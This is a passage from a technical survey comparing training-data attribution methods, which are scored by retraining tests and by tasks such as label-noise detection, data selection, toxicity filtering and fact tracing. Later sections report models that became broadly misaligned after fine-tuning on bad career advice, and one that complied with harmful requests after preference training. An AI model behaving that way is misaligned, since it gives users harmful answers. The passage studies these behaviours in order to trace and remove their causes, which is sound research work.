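Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *dattri*, tested nine attribution methods by their AUC for finding flipped labels, their LDS, and the correlation between their scores and real leave-one-out effects. For the leave-one-out test, they trained a model without each of 5,000 images of handwritten digits in turn, using logistic regression and then a small neural network. They didn't test data selection because Wang and colleagues had shown that even exact Data Shapley values can fail at it.

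Their summary uses three grades: similar to random (−), better than random (+) and much better than random (++). The grades for neural networks are as follows.

| Method | Leave-one-out | LDS | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function, explicit inverse | − | − | − |
| Influence function, conjugate gradients | − | + | + |
| Influence function, LiSSA | − | + | + |
| Influence function, Arnoldi | − | − | + |
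| TracIn | − | + | + |
| Gradient dot product | − | + | + |
| Gradient cosine | − | + | − |
| Representer Points | − | − | + |
| TRAK | − | ++ | ++ |

Seven of the nine methods found flipped labels better than chance, but none predicted leave-one-out effects. The problem may lie in the test rather than the methods, since single leave-one-out effects are noisy in neural networks. LDS agrees better with the AUC. Six of the nine methods have the same grade on both measures, and TRAK is the best on both.

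For logistic regression, eight methods received the top grade for AUC, but only four of them also received it for LDS. The label test was so easy that it didn't separate the methods that best predicted retraining from the rest. DataInf's success against the exact influence formula also showed that good detection doesn't require the most accurate scores.

Gradient cosine fails the label test because the test ranks examples by self-influence, and the cosine of any gradient with itself is 1. Every example gets the same score, so the AUC can't be better than chance. Yet the same method had a positive LDS, which depends on scores for separate test queries. This is a weakness in the whole comparison, because the two tests judge different scores, even though the same formula produces them.

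### Scores from a substitute model

Outsiders often can't compute gradients on the model they want to explain, so they may have to use another model as a proxy. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* tests how much this matters. It computes TRAK scores on various proxies and measures LDS against retrained copies of the target model. With ResNet-9, an image classifier, as the target, the results were:

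| Proxy | Size relative to target | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| Same architecture and size | 1 | 0.32 |
| Smaller ResNet-9 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| TinyResNet | 0.015 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-18 | 2.3 | 0.10 |
| Logistic regression | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Fully connected network | 0.04 | 0.05 |

A similar architecture mattered more than a similar size. Training the proxies to imitate the target's outputs made their outputs closer to the target's but barely changed LDS, so two models can give similar answers without giving similar attributions.

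The reported task experiments don't test whether the fully connected network, with an LDS of 0.05, could still find flipped labels or select good data, because they use models that have the right architecture and were not trained on the target data. If the network could do so, that would show that task success doesn't require scores that predict the target's retraining.

In those experiments, TRAK, influence functions and TracIn had positive LDS values and found flipped labels better than chance, even when the model's weights were random. TRAK was the best on both measures, and Representer Points were close to random. In another experiment, scores were computed with GPT-2, a small language model, before and after fine-tuning on the target text. The LDS was 0.18 before fine-tuning and 0.16 after. Training on the top 60% of examples gave a similar loss with either set of scores, and a lower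 loss than training on a random selection.

LDS tests predictions about new models trained with a given architecture, so the scores don't have to describe any particular trained model. This is why a model that never saw the data can help predict the data's effects. The limited-access experiments show that this is a weakness of LDS for methods like TracIn, which try to explain a single training run. If a company wants to know why its deployed model gives bad advice, a high LDS shows that the scores describe the company's training procedure, but not necessarily that model.

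A small model can serve as a proxy for a large one only if training data affects both in similar ways. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) tests this by training language models with 57 million and 760 million parameters on the same set of data distributions. The small model's losses correlated highly with the large model's, though it took 175 times less compute to train. The strength of the correlation depended on the test data and the proxy's size. According to *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, the same line of work found that TRAK scores from small proxies also approximate those from large models.

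This helps explain why small models could be used to select good training data for larger ones in experiments by Engstrom and colleagues and by Nayak and colleagues. However, the correlation in losses is across whole training distributions. Encyclopedias could be better training data than web forums for two models, even if different encyclopedia articles matter for each.

### An encoder trained to predict retraining

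Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, ran the closest thing to a controlled experiment on the question. They fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 10,000 different subsets of 1,000 examples and recorded its loss on held-out queries. They then trained GTE-Small, a text encoder with 30 million parameters, to predict which of two subsets would give the lower loss on a query. Before this training, GTE-Small measured ordinary text similarity. They call the trained encoder AirRep.

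AirRep still scores examples by similarity, but it uses embeddings trained on the results of retraining. When it scores a group, it also gives more weight to the examples that best match the query instead of just adding up the scores. Comparing GTE-Small with AirRep shows how task performance changes when a similarity score becomes better at predicting retraining.

Sun and colleagues measured LDS on datasets held out of AirRep's training. They also ran a classification test, in which they checked whether the top-ranked training examples have the same label as the query. The labels are the 66 tasks in the instruction dataset FLAN, the 12 source datasets in Tulu, and "safe" or "unsafe" in SafeRLHF. The table lists a large and a small version of LoGra, an influence function with compressed gradients.

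| Method | FLAN: LDS | FLAN: same label | Tulu: LDS | Tulu: same label | SafeRLHF: LDS | SafeRLHF: same label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AirRep | 0.211 | 86.4% | 0.151 | 88.2% | 0.461 | 87.2% |
| LoGra, large | 0.198 | 85.4% | 0.149 | 86.0% | 0.268 | 83.2% |
| LoGra, small | 0.133 | 71.6% | 0.102 | 76.6% | 0.248 | 78.0% |
| GTE-Small | 0.009 | 50.6% | 0.011 | 76.6% | 0.268 | 90.6% |

The two measures rank the methods in the same order on FLAN and differ only in a tie on Tulu, but they disagree on SafeRLHF. There, learning to predict retraining raised the encoder's LDS from 0.268 to 0.461 but lowered its accuracy at matching safety labels from 90.6% to 87.2%. Sun and colleagues suspect that AirRep did worse here because its training data contained no harmful content. That could explain the lower accuracy, but AirRep still predicted retraining on this dataset far better than any other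 method. The simplest reading is that an example can affect the loss on an unsafe query without being unsafe itself, so matching labels measures something other than influence.

The methods that did best at data selection also had the highest LDS. Sun and colleagues selected 1,000 examples for each FLAN task, fine-tuned models on them, and compared the models' answers with the correct ones. AirRep did about as well as LoGra and LESS, and all three did better than GTE-Small and TF-IDF, a score based on shared words. On FLAN, GTE-Small had an LDS of only 0.009 and TF-IDF only 0.025, while the large version of LoGra, LESS and AirRep had 0.164 or more.

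GTE-Small and TF-IDF still selected better data than random choice did, so a score can help choose training data even when it barely predicts how models trained on random subsets will differ. This is probably because a score only has to find the right task fairly often to select useful data. GTE-Small's top matches came from the right task about half the time, which is far better than chance with 66 tasks. Random subsets all contain roughly the same mixture of tasks, so predicting how models trained on them will differ requires much finer distinctions.

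### Data selection and toxicity filtering in DATE-LM

The benchmark *DATE-LM* compares attribution methods on three language-model tasks: data selection, toxicity filtering and factual attribution. It doesn't use LDS, which takes too much compute for large models. But for filtering and factual attribution, it does check each method by deleting the top-ranked examples and retraining once.

For pre-training, each method chose 100,000 of a million web texts, and a one-billion-parameter model continued training on them from an early or a later checkpoint. For fine-tuning, each method chose 10,000 of 200,000 instruction examples for Llama-3.1-8B. The numbers below are accuracies in percent, and those for pre-training are averages over seven tasks. BM25 is a search-engine formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query, giving rare words more weight. MATES uses a small model to predict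 how one training step on a text would change the loss on a reference set.

| Method | Pre-training, early | Pre-training, later | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.7 | 49.8 | 60.2 | 59.6 | 65.6 |
| BM25 | 47.5 | 50.3 | 59.5 | 60.2 | 62.5 |
| Representation similarity | 47.5 | 50.2 | 61.2 | 59.2 | 65.9 |
| Gradient cosine | 47.6 | 50.3 | 58.4 | 57.8 | 65.5 |
| MATES | 47.8 | 50.1 | – | – | – |
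| Educational-value classifier | 47.7 | 50.6 | – | – | – |
| RDS+ | – | – | 62.4 | 59.6 | 66.9 |
| LESS, one checkpoint | – | – | 60.0 | 59.5 | 64.2 |

No method is best in every test, and the differences are small. On MMLU, three random selections scored between 59.4 and 60.9, and LESS scored within that range. In pre-training, the best method at the later checkpoint was a classifier that rates how educational a text is and uses no information about the model it selects data for.

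*DATE-LM* also includes a version of MATES that measures the effect of a training step instead of predicting it, by taking the step and recording the change in loss on the reference set. This is a real counterfactual effect, though only of a single step. Selecting texts by it gave 50.4% at the later checkpoint, slightly less than the educational-value classifier's 50.6%. The reference set tests something different from the seven evaluation tasks, and the effect of one step may not predict the effect of many. Still, correctly measuring the effects of individual examples again did not produce the best selection.

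In toxicity filtering, the experimenters hide fewer than 100 unsafe conversations among 10,000 harmless ones, and the methods must find them using some held-out unsafe examples. They repeat this with unsafe data from ToxicChat, XSTest and JailbreakBench. The table compares detection with retraining for Llama-3.1-8B. The last three columns give the share of answers that GPT-4o rated fully unsafe after the experimenters removed the top 30 examples and retrained. Wildguard is a content classifier for unsafe text, and GradSafe compares gradients with those of known unsafe text.

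| Removed examples | AUPRC, average | ToxicChat | XSTest | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 30 by representation similarity | 0.989 | 29.3% | 80.0% | 74.0% |
| Top 30 by Wildguard | 0.827 | 27.3% | 86.0% | 58.7% |
| Top 30 by LESS | 0.627 | 22.7% | 72.0% | 55.3% |
| Top 30 by GradSafe | 0.546 | 30.7% | 80.0% | 70.0% |
| None | – | 40.7% | 86.0% | 60.0% |
| All unsafe examples | – | 32.0% | 62.0% | 56.0% |

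Representation similarity detected the unsafe examples almost perfectly, so nearly all of its top 30 must have been unsafe. LESS was much worse at detection, but removing its top 30 made the model safer on all three collections than removing any other method's top 30. The method with the highest AUPRC was therefore not the best one for improving the model.

The individual rates are not very reliable, because each is an average over five rounds of answers, apparently to only 10 or 30 prompts per collection. Some are also implausible as effects of the removed data. For example, removing 30 mostly unsafe examples seems to have raised the unsafe rate on JailbreakBench from 60% to 74%. But *DATE-LM* repeats the experiment on two smaller models, and LESS has the lowest rate in all nine combinations of model and collection, which is hard to explain by luck. In eight of the nine, its rate is also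 lower than when no data is removed.

In a harder version of the task, the harmless data includes refusals, in which the model is asked something harmful and declines. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUPRC of representation similarity fell to 0.585 and that of LESS to 0.372, while Wildguard's hardly changed at 0.817. The attribution methods ranked many refusals near the top. Training on refusals should make unsafe answers less likely, so an accurate attribution score should rank them near the bottom. The scores appear to depend more on the subject and style of the conversations than on whether training on them makes unsafe answers more or less likely. However, the published retraining results cover only the version without refusals, so the effect of training on these refusals is still a guess.

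These detection results also depend on the queries, which are held-out examples with unsafe answers written in advance. When *DATE-LM* instead uses unsafe answers that the model itself produced, the AUPRC of LESS on a one-billion-parameter model falls from 0.724 to 0.006 on XSTest and from 1.000 to 0.002 on JailbreakBench. A random ranking would score about 0.007 on both. Someone investigating a real failure starts with an answer the model produced, so success with prewritten answers is weak evidence that the method would work for them.

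### Finding the source of a fact

Fact tracing can mean finding the documents that state a fact or finding the documents that made the model give it as an answer. Akyürek and colleagues created the benchmark FTRACE for this task in 2022, and Chang and colleagues studied it in 2024 with TrackStar, a gradient method designed for pre-training data. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that BM25 beat the gradient methods at finding supporting documents in both studies. Park and colleagues had found that BM25 was far better than TRAK at finding such documents, but that removing TRAK's highest-ranked documents hurt the model's accuracy more than removing BM25's. *DATE-LM* describes its removal results as consistent with those of both Park and colleagues and Chang and colleagues.

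Its experiment with FTRACE shows how much the two rankings can differ. The training data contains ten supporting examples for each of 285 facts, plus thousands of irrelevant ones. In the table, "recall" is the share of a fact's supporting examples that rank in the top 50, and "facts kept" is the share of facts that the model still gets right after retraining without the top ten examples.

| Method | Pythia-1B: recall | Pythia-1B: facts kept | Llama-3.2-1B: recall | Llama-3.2-1B: facts kept | Llama-3.1-8B: recall | Llama-3.1-8B: facts kept |
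|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.78 | 49% | 0.86 | 36% | 0.87 | 39% |
| Representation similarity | 0.12 | 57% | 0.45 | 36% | 0.37 | 40% |
| LESS | 0.17 | 37% | 0.17 | 30% | 0.04 | 29% |

On the largest model, LESS missed about 96% of the supporting examples, but removing the examples it chose made the model forget more facts than removing those BM25 chose. Someone who judged these methods by recall would conclude that LESS had failed.

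*DATE-LM* attributes BM25's high recall to the wording that supporting examples share with the queries, so its main factual task uses the planted false facts, such as Canada in place of Italy. On that task, gradient methods lead on both recall and the drop in planted answers. Calculated from the published results, the Spearman correlation between the two measures is about 0.72 for Pythia-1B (seven methods), 0.58 for Llama-3.2-1B (seven methods) and 1 for Llama-3.1-8B (five methods).

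Even there, methods with equal recall can differ widely after retraining. On Llama-3.1-8B, gradient cosine and representation similarity both had a recall of 0.63, but after removal and retraining, the model gave the planted answer 1% of the time for gradient cosine and 20% for representation similarity. *DATE-LM* also presents the agreement in rank as a reason for designing the task this way, so that agreement doesn't show how often retrieval and retraining agree on other tasks.

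It also doesn't give the rate for a model retrained with nothing removed. The queries include only those for which the original model gave the planted answer in every run, so some answers would probably change in any new training run.

Yu and colleagues include this control in a larger experiment. They fine-tuned mT5-small, a language model with 300 million parameters, on 1.56 million examples from FTRACE and chose 50 facts that it had learned. When they retrained the model on all the data with new random seeds, it knew 86% of these facts on average. Without the control, they would have mistaken the 14% it didn't know for an effect of removing examples. They then removed 11,522 examples for each attribution method, the same number as state one of the 50 facts.

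| Removed examples | Share of fact-stating examples removed | Drop in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All that state one of the facts | 100% | 9 ± 3 |
| BM25 | 76% | 15 ± 5 |
| Gradient dot product | 8% | 7 ± 3 |
| TRAK | 13% | 8 ± 2 |
| EK-FAC | 17% | 30 ± 2 |
| Gradient dot product, changed loss | 17% | 22 ± 3 |
| TRAK, changed loss | 24% | 40 ± 4 |
| EK-FAC, changed loss | 27% | 44 ± 2 |

Removing every example that stated a fact lowered accuracy by only 9 points, while removing EK-FAC's choices, most of which stated none of the facts, lowered it by 30. Presumably mT5-small had learned much about these facts in pre-training and needed the fine-tuning data mainly to learn how to answer. Consistent with this, removing EK-FAC's choices with the changed loss also lowered accuracy on other facts of the same kind by 15 points, compared with about 2 points for BM25's. Yu and colleagues conclude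 that some high-ranking examples teach a whole pattern of answers, not just the evidence for one fact.

The original version of TRAK did better than BM25 in Park and colleagues' experiment, which averaged TRAK over ten models, but not in Yu and colleagues' experiment, which used one model.

Recall is a bad guide for comparing BM25 with gradient methods but a good one for comparing gradient methods with each other. Across the ten gradient-based rankings that Yu and colleagues list, including some variants not shown above, the share of fact-stating examples removed has a Spearman correlation of about 0.93 with the drop in accuracy. Task results may therefore help researchers improve one kind of method, even when those results mislead them about which kind to use.

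### A changed loss that improves both results

The changed loss is itself informative, because it improves both retrieval and removal by departing from the loss that trained the model. Language models normally train on cross-entropy, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct token. Yu and colleagues compute gradients of the negative log-odds instead, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The derivatives with respect to $p$ are $-\frac{1}{p}$ and $-\frac{1}{p(1-p)}$, so

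$$\nabla_\theta\,(-\log p) = (1-p)\;\nabla_\theta\Big(-\log\tfrac{p}{1-p}\Big).$$

The cross-entropy and log-odds gradients point in the same direction, but cross-entropy shrinks the gradient of any token that the model predicts confidently. When the model gives a token probability $p=0.99$, the cross-entropy gradient is 1% of the log-odds gradient, and at $p=0.5$ it is half. By the end of training, the model may give a probability near 1 to the token that states a fact. Under cross-entropy, that token then barely counts in the score, although it could have had a large effect earlier in training. The log-odds loss restores the token's weight in the score.

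Yu and colleagues developed this change on their own benchmark, CATT. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as that a made-up function always returns a certain value. These facts appear nowhere else, so the model's answers must come from the documents that teach them. BM25 again found nearly all of these documents, because the invented names are easy to match.

Most gradient methods did badly. TRAK's recall was about 0.9 with 50 facts and one document per fact, but below 0.1 with 50 documents per fact. EK-FAC's recall fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Yu and colleagues blame averaging over whole documents, which obscures the effect of the few relevant tokens. Scoring each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens, together with the changed loss, raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points across six methods. Gradient dot products, which had almost failed entirely, then found nearly every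 document about the invented functions.

But as with the redundant poisoned images, removing one of 50 documents that teach the same fact probably changes little. Even a correct score for that document would therefore be small, and a slight error could lower its rank. High recall on CATT shows that a method can find the group of documents that taught the fact, but not that it can predict the effect of removing one of them.

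The experiment with mT5-small supports this distinction. Changing the loss improved the retraining results as well as retrieval. Averaging only the top ten tokens, which helped greatly in finding documents on CATT, changed the drop in accuracy after retraining by at most six points in either direction.

### The size of the models and of the comparisons

Only Deng and colleagues, Sun and colleagues, and the limited-access experiments report both LDS and task results. The largest network in *dattri* has 13 million parameters, and the largest target model in the limited-access experiments is GPT-2, with 124 million. Sun and colleagues use models with up to seven billion parameters, but they fine-tune existing models on small sets of examples. *DATE-LM* and Yu and colleagues retrain only after removing top-ranked examples, so their retraining doesn't test whether the remaining examples are in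 the right order.

None of these studies uses retraining to measure the effect of data used to pre-train a large language model from scratch. The influence of one document might be harder to detect in that setting, because thousands of others can contain the same information. It is also unclear whether BM25 would still find most of the documents that state a fact, since a web-scale corpus can state that fact in many more ways than a benchmark does.

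The number of methods also limits what these comparisons can show. With five methods, as in the comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, two unrelated rankings have a 1 in 120 chance of agreeing perfectly, and adding a single method can change the result. Adding BM25 and the removal of all fact-stating examples to the ten gradient-based rankings on mT5-small lowers the correlation from about 0.93 to about 0.44.

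## Removing the top-ranked examples to remove a behavior

If deleting the top-ranked examples and retraining makes a behavior much rarer than deleting a random set of the same size does, the top-ranked examples contributed to the behavior. This is stronger evidence than detection can give, but each removal tests one group of examples at one size and gives a single number for the whole group.

In the career-advice experiment in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, removing the top-ranked 20% of the 5,900 training examples (1,180 examples) lowers the misalignment rate by about five points. If the effects add up, each removed example contributed about 0.004 points on average. The rate would fall by the same amount whether all 1,180 contributed equally or 100 of them contributed 0.05 points each and the rest contributed nothing. Giving them all nearly the same score would be right in the first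 case and badly wrong in the second, so the drop is little evidence that the scores of individual examples are correct.

### Bad career advice

The experimenters fine-tuned the language model OLMo 3 7B on the wrong advice and then collected ten answers to each of 44 questions. Most of the questions were about other topics, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world or how to put out burning oil. A second language model rated each answer from 0 to 9 for how well it agreed with human values, and answers below 3 counted as misaligned.

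To build the attribution query from these answers, the experimenters weighted each answer's gradient by the difference between its rating and the average rating for the same question. Aligned and misaligned answers therefore counted with opposite signs, which mostly cancels what all the answers have in common, such as being in English or giving advice. The experimenters then ranked the training examples with EK-FAC or gradient cosine, and trained 12 models for each removal, using different initializations and data orders.

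Removing the top-ranked 20% of examples lowered the misalignment rate from about 45% to 40%, and removing the bottom 20% raised it to almost 55%. Every example in this dataset is bad advice, so the scores can't have succeeded just by separating bad advice from good. Removing the same number of examples at random took out just as much bad advice but hardly changed the rate. Li and colleagues' experiment with wrong image labels had no such control.

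The experimenters also ruled out some simpler explanations. Removing data shortens training, but the results were similar when they repeated some of the remaining examples to keep the number of updates constant. Removing the top examples ranked by length or training loss had little or no effect on misalignment. Attribution rankings made from half of the questions gave results similar to those from the full set.

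EK-FAC did only slightly better than gradient cosine, so the removal results give little reason to think that the full influence formula is necessary.

The lowest-ranked 20% of examples apparently have opposite effects on misalignment depending on whether the rest of the data is present, which a single score per example can't represent. A model trained on only these examples still became misaligned, but removing them from the full dataset made misalignment more common. They probably dilute the more harmful examples, since an update on mild advice partly offsets an update on terrible advice.

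The model trained on the lowest-ranked 20% of examples was also worse at the narrow task of giving bad career advice. It did so slightly less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for the model trained on all the examples. Some of the difference in broad misalignment may therefore reflect how well the examples teach bad career advice in particular.

### Training on successive tenths

Removing only the highest- and lowest-ranked examples doesn't test the ranking of those in between. The experimenters point out that the results would look the same if the data contained some strongly harmful examples, some that counteract them, and a large middle group whose effects are all equal. They therefore divided the ranking into ten equal parts and trained separate models on each part.

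Models trained on the highest-ranked tenth had a misalignment rate about 20 points higher than models trained on a random tenth, and models trained on the lowest-ranked tenth had a rate about 20 points lower. The rate fell across the whole range of the ranking, though not at every step. This is much better evidence for the ranking than removing its two ends, because it also tests the middle. However, like Nayak and colleagues' experiment with ten groups, it measures the effect of fine-tuning a model on one group alone, not the effect of removing that group from the full dataset.

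The averages of large groups can also follow the predicted order when the scores for single examples are poor. Suppose the scores correlate at only 0.2 with the true effects, both are normally distributed, and effects add up. The top tenth of a normal distribution averages 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so the true effects of the top-scoring tenth would average 0.2 × 1.75 = 0.35 standard deviations above the mean, and those of the bottom tenth 0.35 below it. With 590 examples in each tenth, chance would move these averages by only about 0.04. The two middle tenths would differ by only 0.05, so chance could easily reverse their order. Even scores that predict single effects poorly should therefore produce a clear overall trend with a few exceptions.

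Training on a smaller selection, 5% of the data or about 295 examples, gave a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while another selection of the same size gave only 20%. When examples were repeated to keep the number of updates constant, the top 1% was enough to produce most of the misalignment, and the bottom 1% produced hardly any. These groups, of 59 examples each, are the smallest for which the scores predicted the result of training, but they come from the extreme ends of the ranking.

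### Comparison with a harmfulness classifier

The experimenters compared attribution with WildGuard, the content classifier that *DATE-LM* also tested. WildGuard labels all the career advice as unsafe, so they ranked the examples by the probability it gave to that label. Removing the 20% that WildGuard rated most harmful did not significantly change the misalignment rate. Removing the 20% it rated least harmful raised the rate to about 47%, compared with almost 55% when they used the attribution scores instead. Training on successive tenths of WildGuard's ranking did produce a trend, though usually a weaker one than with attribution.

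In another experiment, half of the advice was good and half was bad. WildGuard identified the bad advice almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, while EK-FAC had an AUC of 0.9171. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* says in one sentence that WildGuard changed the misalignment rate as effectively as EK-FAC did, and in the next that EK-FAC filtered the data better. The results in its appendix support the second statement, but removing the top 20% and retraining led to only slightly less misalignment with EK-FAC than with WildGuard.

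EK-FAC achieved this even though it left more bad advice in the data. Of every 100 examples, 50 were bad. WildGuard's top 20 were all bad, so removing them left 30 bad examples among 80, or 37.5%. About 96% of EK-FAC's top 20 were bad, so removing them left about 31 among 80, or 38.5%. The bad examples that EK-FAC removed must therefore have been somewhat more harmful on average, unless the small difference is noise. A tester who looked only at the AUCs would have strongly preferred WildGuard.

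It may still be possible to judge influence by reading the examples. WildGuard's developers did not build it to distinguish degrees of bad career advice, and the experimenters think better harmfulness baselines may exist. Many differences between high-ranked and low-ranked examples are obvious from the text. In one of the highest-ranked examples, the assistant tells a landscaper who wants to become an interior designer to avoid all courses and watch home renovation shows for six months. In one of the lowest-ranked, it tells a business analyst who wants to move into sales to read about negotiation and practice sales pitches with friends, which is close to good advice.

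The experimenters also had a language model rate the examples for qualities such as wrongness, overconfidence and potential for harm. The ratings for wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with the influence scores. But selecting training data by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than selecting it by influence did.

Scores from other models provide further evidence that influence depends on more than how bad the advice sounds. The experimenters ranked OLMo's training data using scores from models in the Qwen and Llama families. Removing data by these rankings usually changed OLMo's behavior less than removing it by OLMo's own scores. For car advice, the correlations between different models' scores were mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, but for career and educational advice some were negative. Scores from the same model with different random seeds had correlations of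 0.75 to 0.85. If the scores depended only on the text, the choice of model should hardly matter. These results don't show whether the scores measure influence or a similarity in the model's own internal representations.

### A similarity score that passes the test

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* tests a score based on activation similarity by removing the top-ranked training examples. The behavior it targets was not planted. After training on preference pairs, OLMo 2 sometimes complied with harmful requests that came with a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". It gave harmful answers 7.63% of the time on 120 such prompts, with 100 answers each, whereas it almost never did so before this training. Some of the pairs had a harmful answer as the accepted response and a refusal as the rejected one.

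To find these pairs, the experimenters collected harmful and harmless answers to 150 prompts that triggered the behavior. They fed all the answers through the model from before preference training and averaged its activations over each answer. The average difference between harmful and harmless answers is a vector $v$ that points toward the behavior. For a training pair with prompt $p$, accepted response $r^+$ and rejected response $r^-$, the score is

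$$\tau=\cos\big(v,\ a(p,r^+)-a(p,r^-)\big),$$

where $a$ is the average activation at one layer. The formula uses no gradient and no Hessian.

They compared this score with a version of LESS that used the same 150 prompts and with a language-model judge that rated how much more toxic the accepted response was than the rejected one. For each method, they either removed the top-ranked pairs or switched the accepted and rejected responses, then repeated the preference training. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers after this retraining.

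| Method | Remove 3,000 | Remove 12,000 | Remove 30,000 | Switch 3,000 | Switch 12,000 | Switch 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation similarity | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |
| LESS | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| Language-model judge | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |

Activation similarity gave the best results in the table when it was used to choose 30,000 pairs, or about 8% of the data, to remove or switch. Removing them lowered the rate of harmful answers to 2.9%, and switching them lowered it to 1.7%. At this size, activation similarity passed the counterfactual test and beat a method derived from an estimate of influence. Ranking the whole dataset with it cost an estimated $30, compared with $320 for LESS and $500 for the judge.

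However, the ranking of the methods depends on how many pairs are removed. With 3,000 removed, both LESS and the judge did better than activation similarity. With 12,000 removed, LESS was slightly ahead. Any of the three methods could have come first in a test that used only one size.

Some of these differences may also be noise. The three random removals should have had little effect, but they gave rates from 6.67% to 8.18%. The reported confidence intervals cover variation between prompts but not between training runs. The LESS result is especially odd, because the rate rose from 3.10% to 5.78% when the experimenters removed another 18,000 pairs. They suggest that gradient scores become less reliable for examples less like the query. The additional pairs might also have taught the model to refuse, or the retraining might have gone differently by chance.

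The random baseline is particularly important for switching, because switching 30,000 random pairs lowered the rate of harmful answers from 7.63% to 4.96%, almost half the drop from switching pairs chosen by activation similarity. Switching also reduced accuracy on grade-school math from 72.5% to about 68%, whichever method chose the pairs. Removing pairs did not reduce math accuracy, so general damage to the model can't easily explain why removal made harmful answers rarer.

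Twenty language models had written the responses, and the experimenters also used the rankings to choose which models' responses to remove. For each ranking, they found the four models with the largest share of their accepted responses in the top 3,000, and removed every pair containing a response from any of them. This lowered the rate of harmful answers to 2.33% for activation similarity, 3.28% for LESS and 3.03% for the judge. But counting only pairs whose accepted response came from one of the four models, the experimenters removed about 99,000 pairs for activation similarity, 49,000 for LESS and 32,000 for the judge. It is therefore hard to say how much of the better result for activation similarity came from a better choice of models.

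A related score used the highest similarity to any of the 150 individual differences instead of their average. It gave the best result when the experimenters removed pairs by origin (1.17%), and did about as well as the average when they switched 30,000 pairs. But when they removed its top 30,000 pairs, the rate was 4.52%, worse than with the judge.

### Why similarity can predict the effect of training

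The success of activation similarity is less surprising if we look at what a simplified version of preference training does. Suppose a model rates a response by a linear readout of fixed activations, $w^\top a(p,r)$. Write $d=a(p,r^+)-a(p,r^-)$ for a training pair and $m=w^\top d$ for how strongly the model already prefers the accepted response. Training minimizes $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, so one gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ gives

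$$w'=w+\eta\,\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\,d.$$

The model's preference for a harmful answer over a harmless one then changes by

$$\eta\,\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\,v^\top d.$$

The similarity score depends on the directions of $v$ and $d$ but omits their lengths and the factor $1-\sigma(m)$, which is small when the model already has the right preference. The score therefore only roughly estimates the effect of a real training step, at least in this simplified model. Ordinary representation similarity matches only a step on an artificial loss that ignores the label.

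The difference between accepted and rejected responses also makes the score's sign meaningful. The score is positive if the accepted response is harmful and the rejected one is a refusal, and negative if the two are switched. The experimenters did find negative scores for pairs in which the refusal was accepted. In *DATE-LM*'s toxicity filtering, by contrast, attribution methods ranked many refusals near the top, because refusals resemble unsafe conversations.

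A removal test therefore can't distinguish "similarity" from "counterfactual validity", because a score can have both. A similarity score can predict the effects of retraining if it compares examples along the directions in which training moves the model. Passing the test shows that the score identified a group of examples that mattered, whatever it was meant to measure. It doesn't show that the method's derivation is correct, or that a pair with a similarity of 0.6 has twice the effect of one with 0.3.

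### Concept Influence and its cheaper versions

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, derive similarity scores from influence functions in several steps. They start with a direction $v$ in the model's activations that represents a trait such as "evil". Instead of the loss on a particular answer, their behavior surrogate is the strength of the activations in this direction:

$$I_v(z)=\nabla_\theta\big(v^\top a(x_{\text{test}})\big)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z).$$

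Concept Influence is meant to stop the scores from depending too much on the wording of the test answer. In one example, a model gave violent advice on revenge in an answer that also mentioned identity verification and privacy laws. Ordinary influence functions linked this answer to training data about legal terms and tax relief, while Concept Influence linked it to data about crime and conspiracy theories.

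They simplify the formula by replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix and ignoring how an update on one input affects the activations on another. This leaves $v^\top\nabla_a L(z)$, where the gradient is taken with respect to the activations. They then replace the gradient with the difference between the activations for the training answer and those for the answer the model itself would have given, which gives a score called projection difference. This last step is justified by a rough argument, not an exact derivation. The simplest score, the vector filter, also leaves out the model's own answer. In the table, $a(x,y)$ is the activation for a training prompt $x$ with its answer $y$, and $y'$ is the model's own answer.

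| Method | Score | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Uses gradients, Hessian and test answer | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | Uses gradients, Hessian and $v$ | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection difference | $v^\top\big(a(x,y)-a(x,y')\big)$ | 142 seconds |
| Vector filter | $v^\top a(x,y)$ | 57 seconds |

The times for the first two methods do not include computing the inverse Hessian.

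Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, each half harmless and half harmful. The harmful halves contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or wrong solutions to math problems. They removed the highest- or lowest-ranked examples, retrained the model, and had a language model rate how "evil" the retrained model's answers were. Concept Influence gave the best results on all four datasets.

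For opinions and medical advice, the two scores that need little compute did better than ordinary influence functions. For the math problems, the vector filter sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples, and projection difference was less reliable than influence functions. A wrong answer to a math problem doesn't look evil, so similarity to an "evil" direction may miss it even if training on it affects the trait. This is one of the few results in which gradients seem to provide information that similarity does not. The ranking of the methods also changed with the trait and model. For sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, projection difference was the best method on the opinions and medical data. On Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary influence functions did worse than the methods that use $v$.

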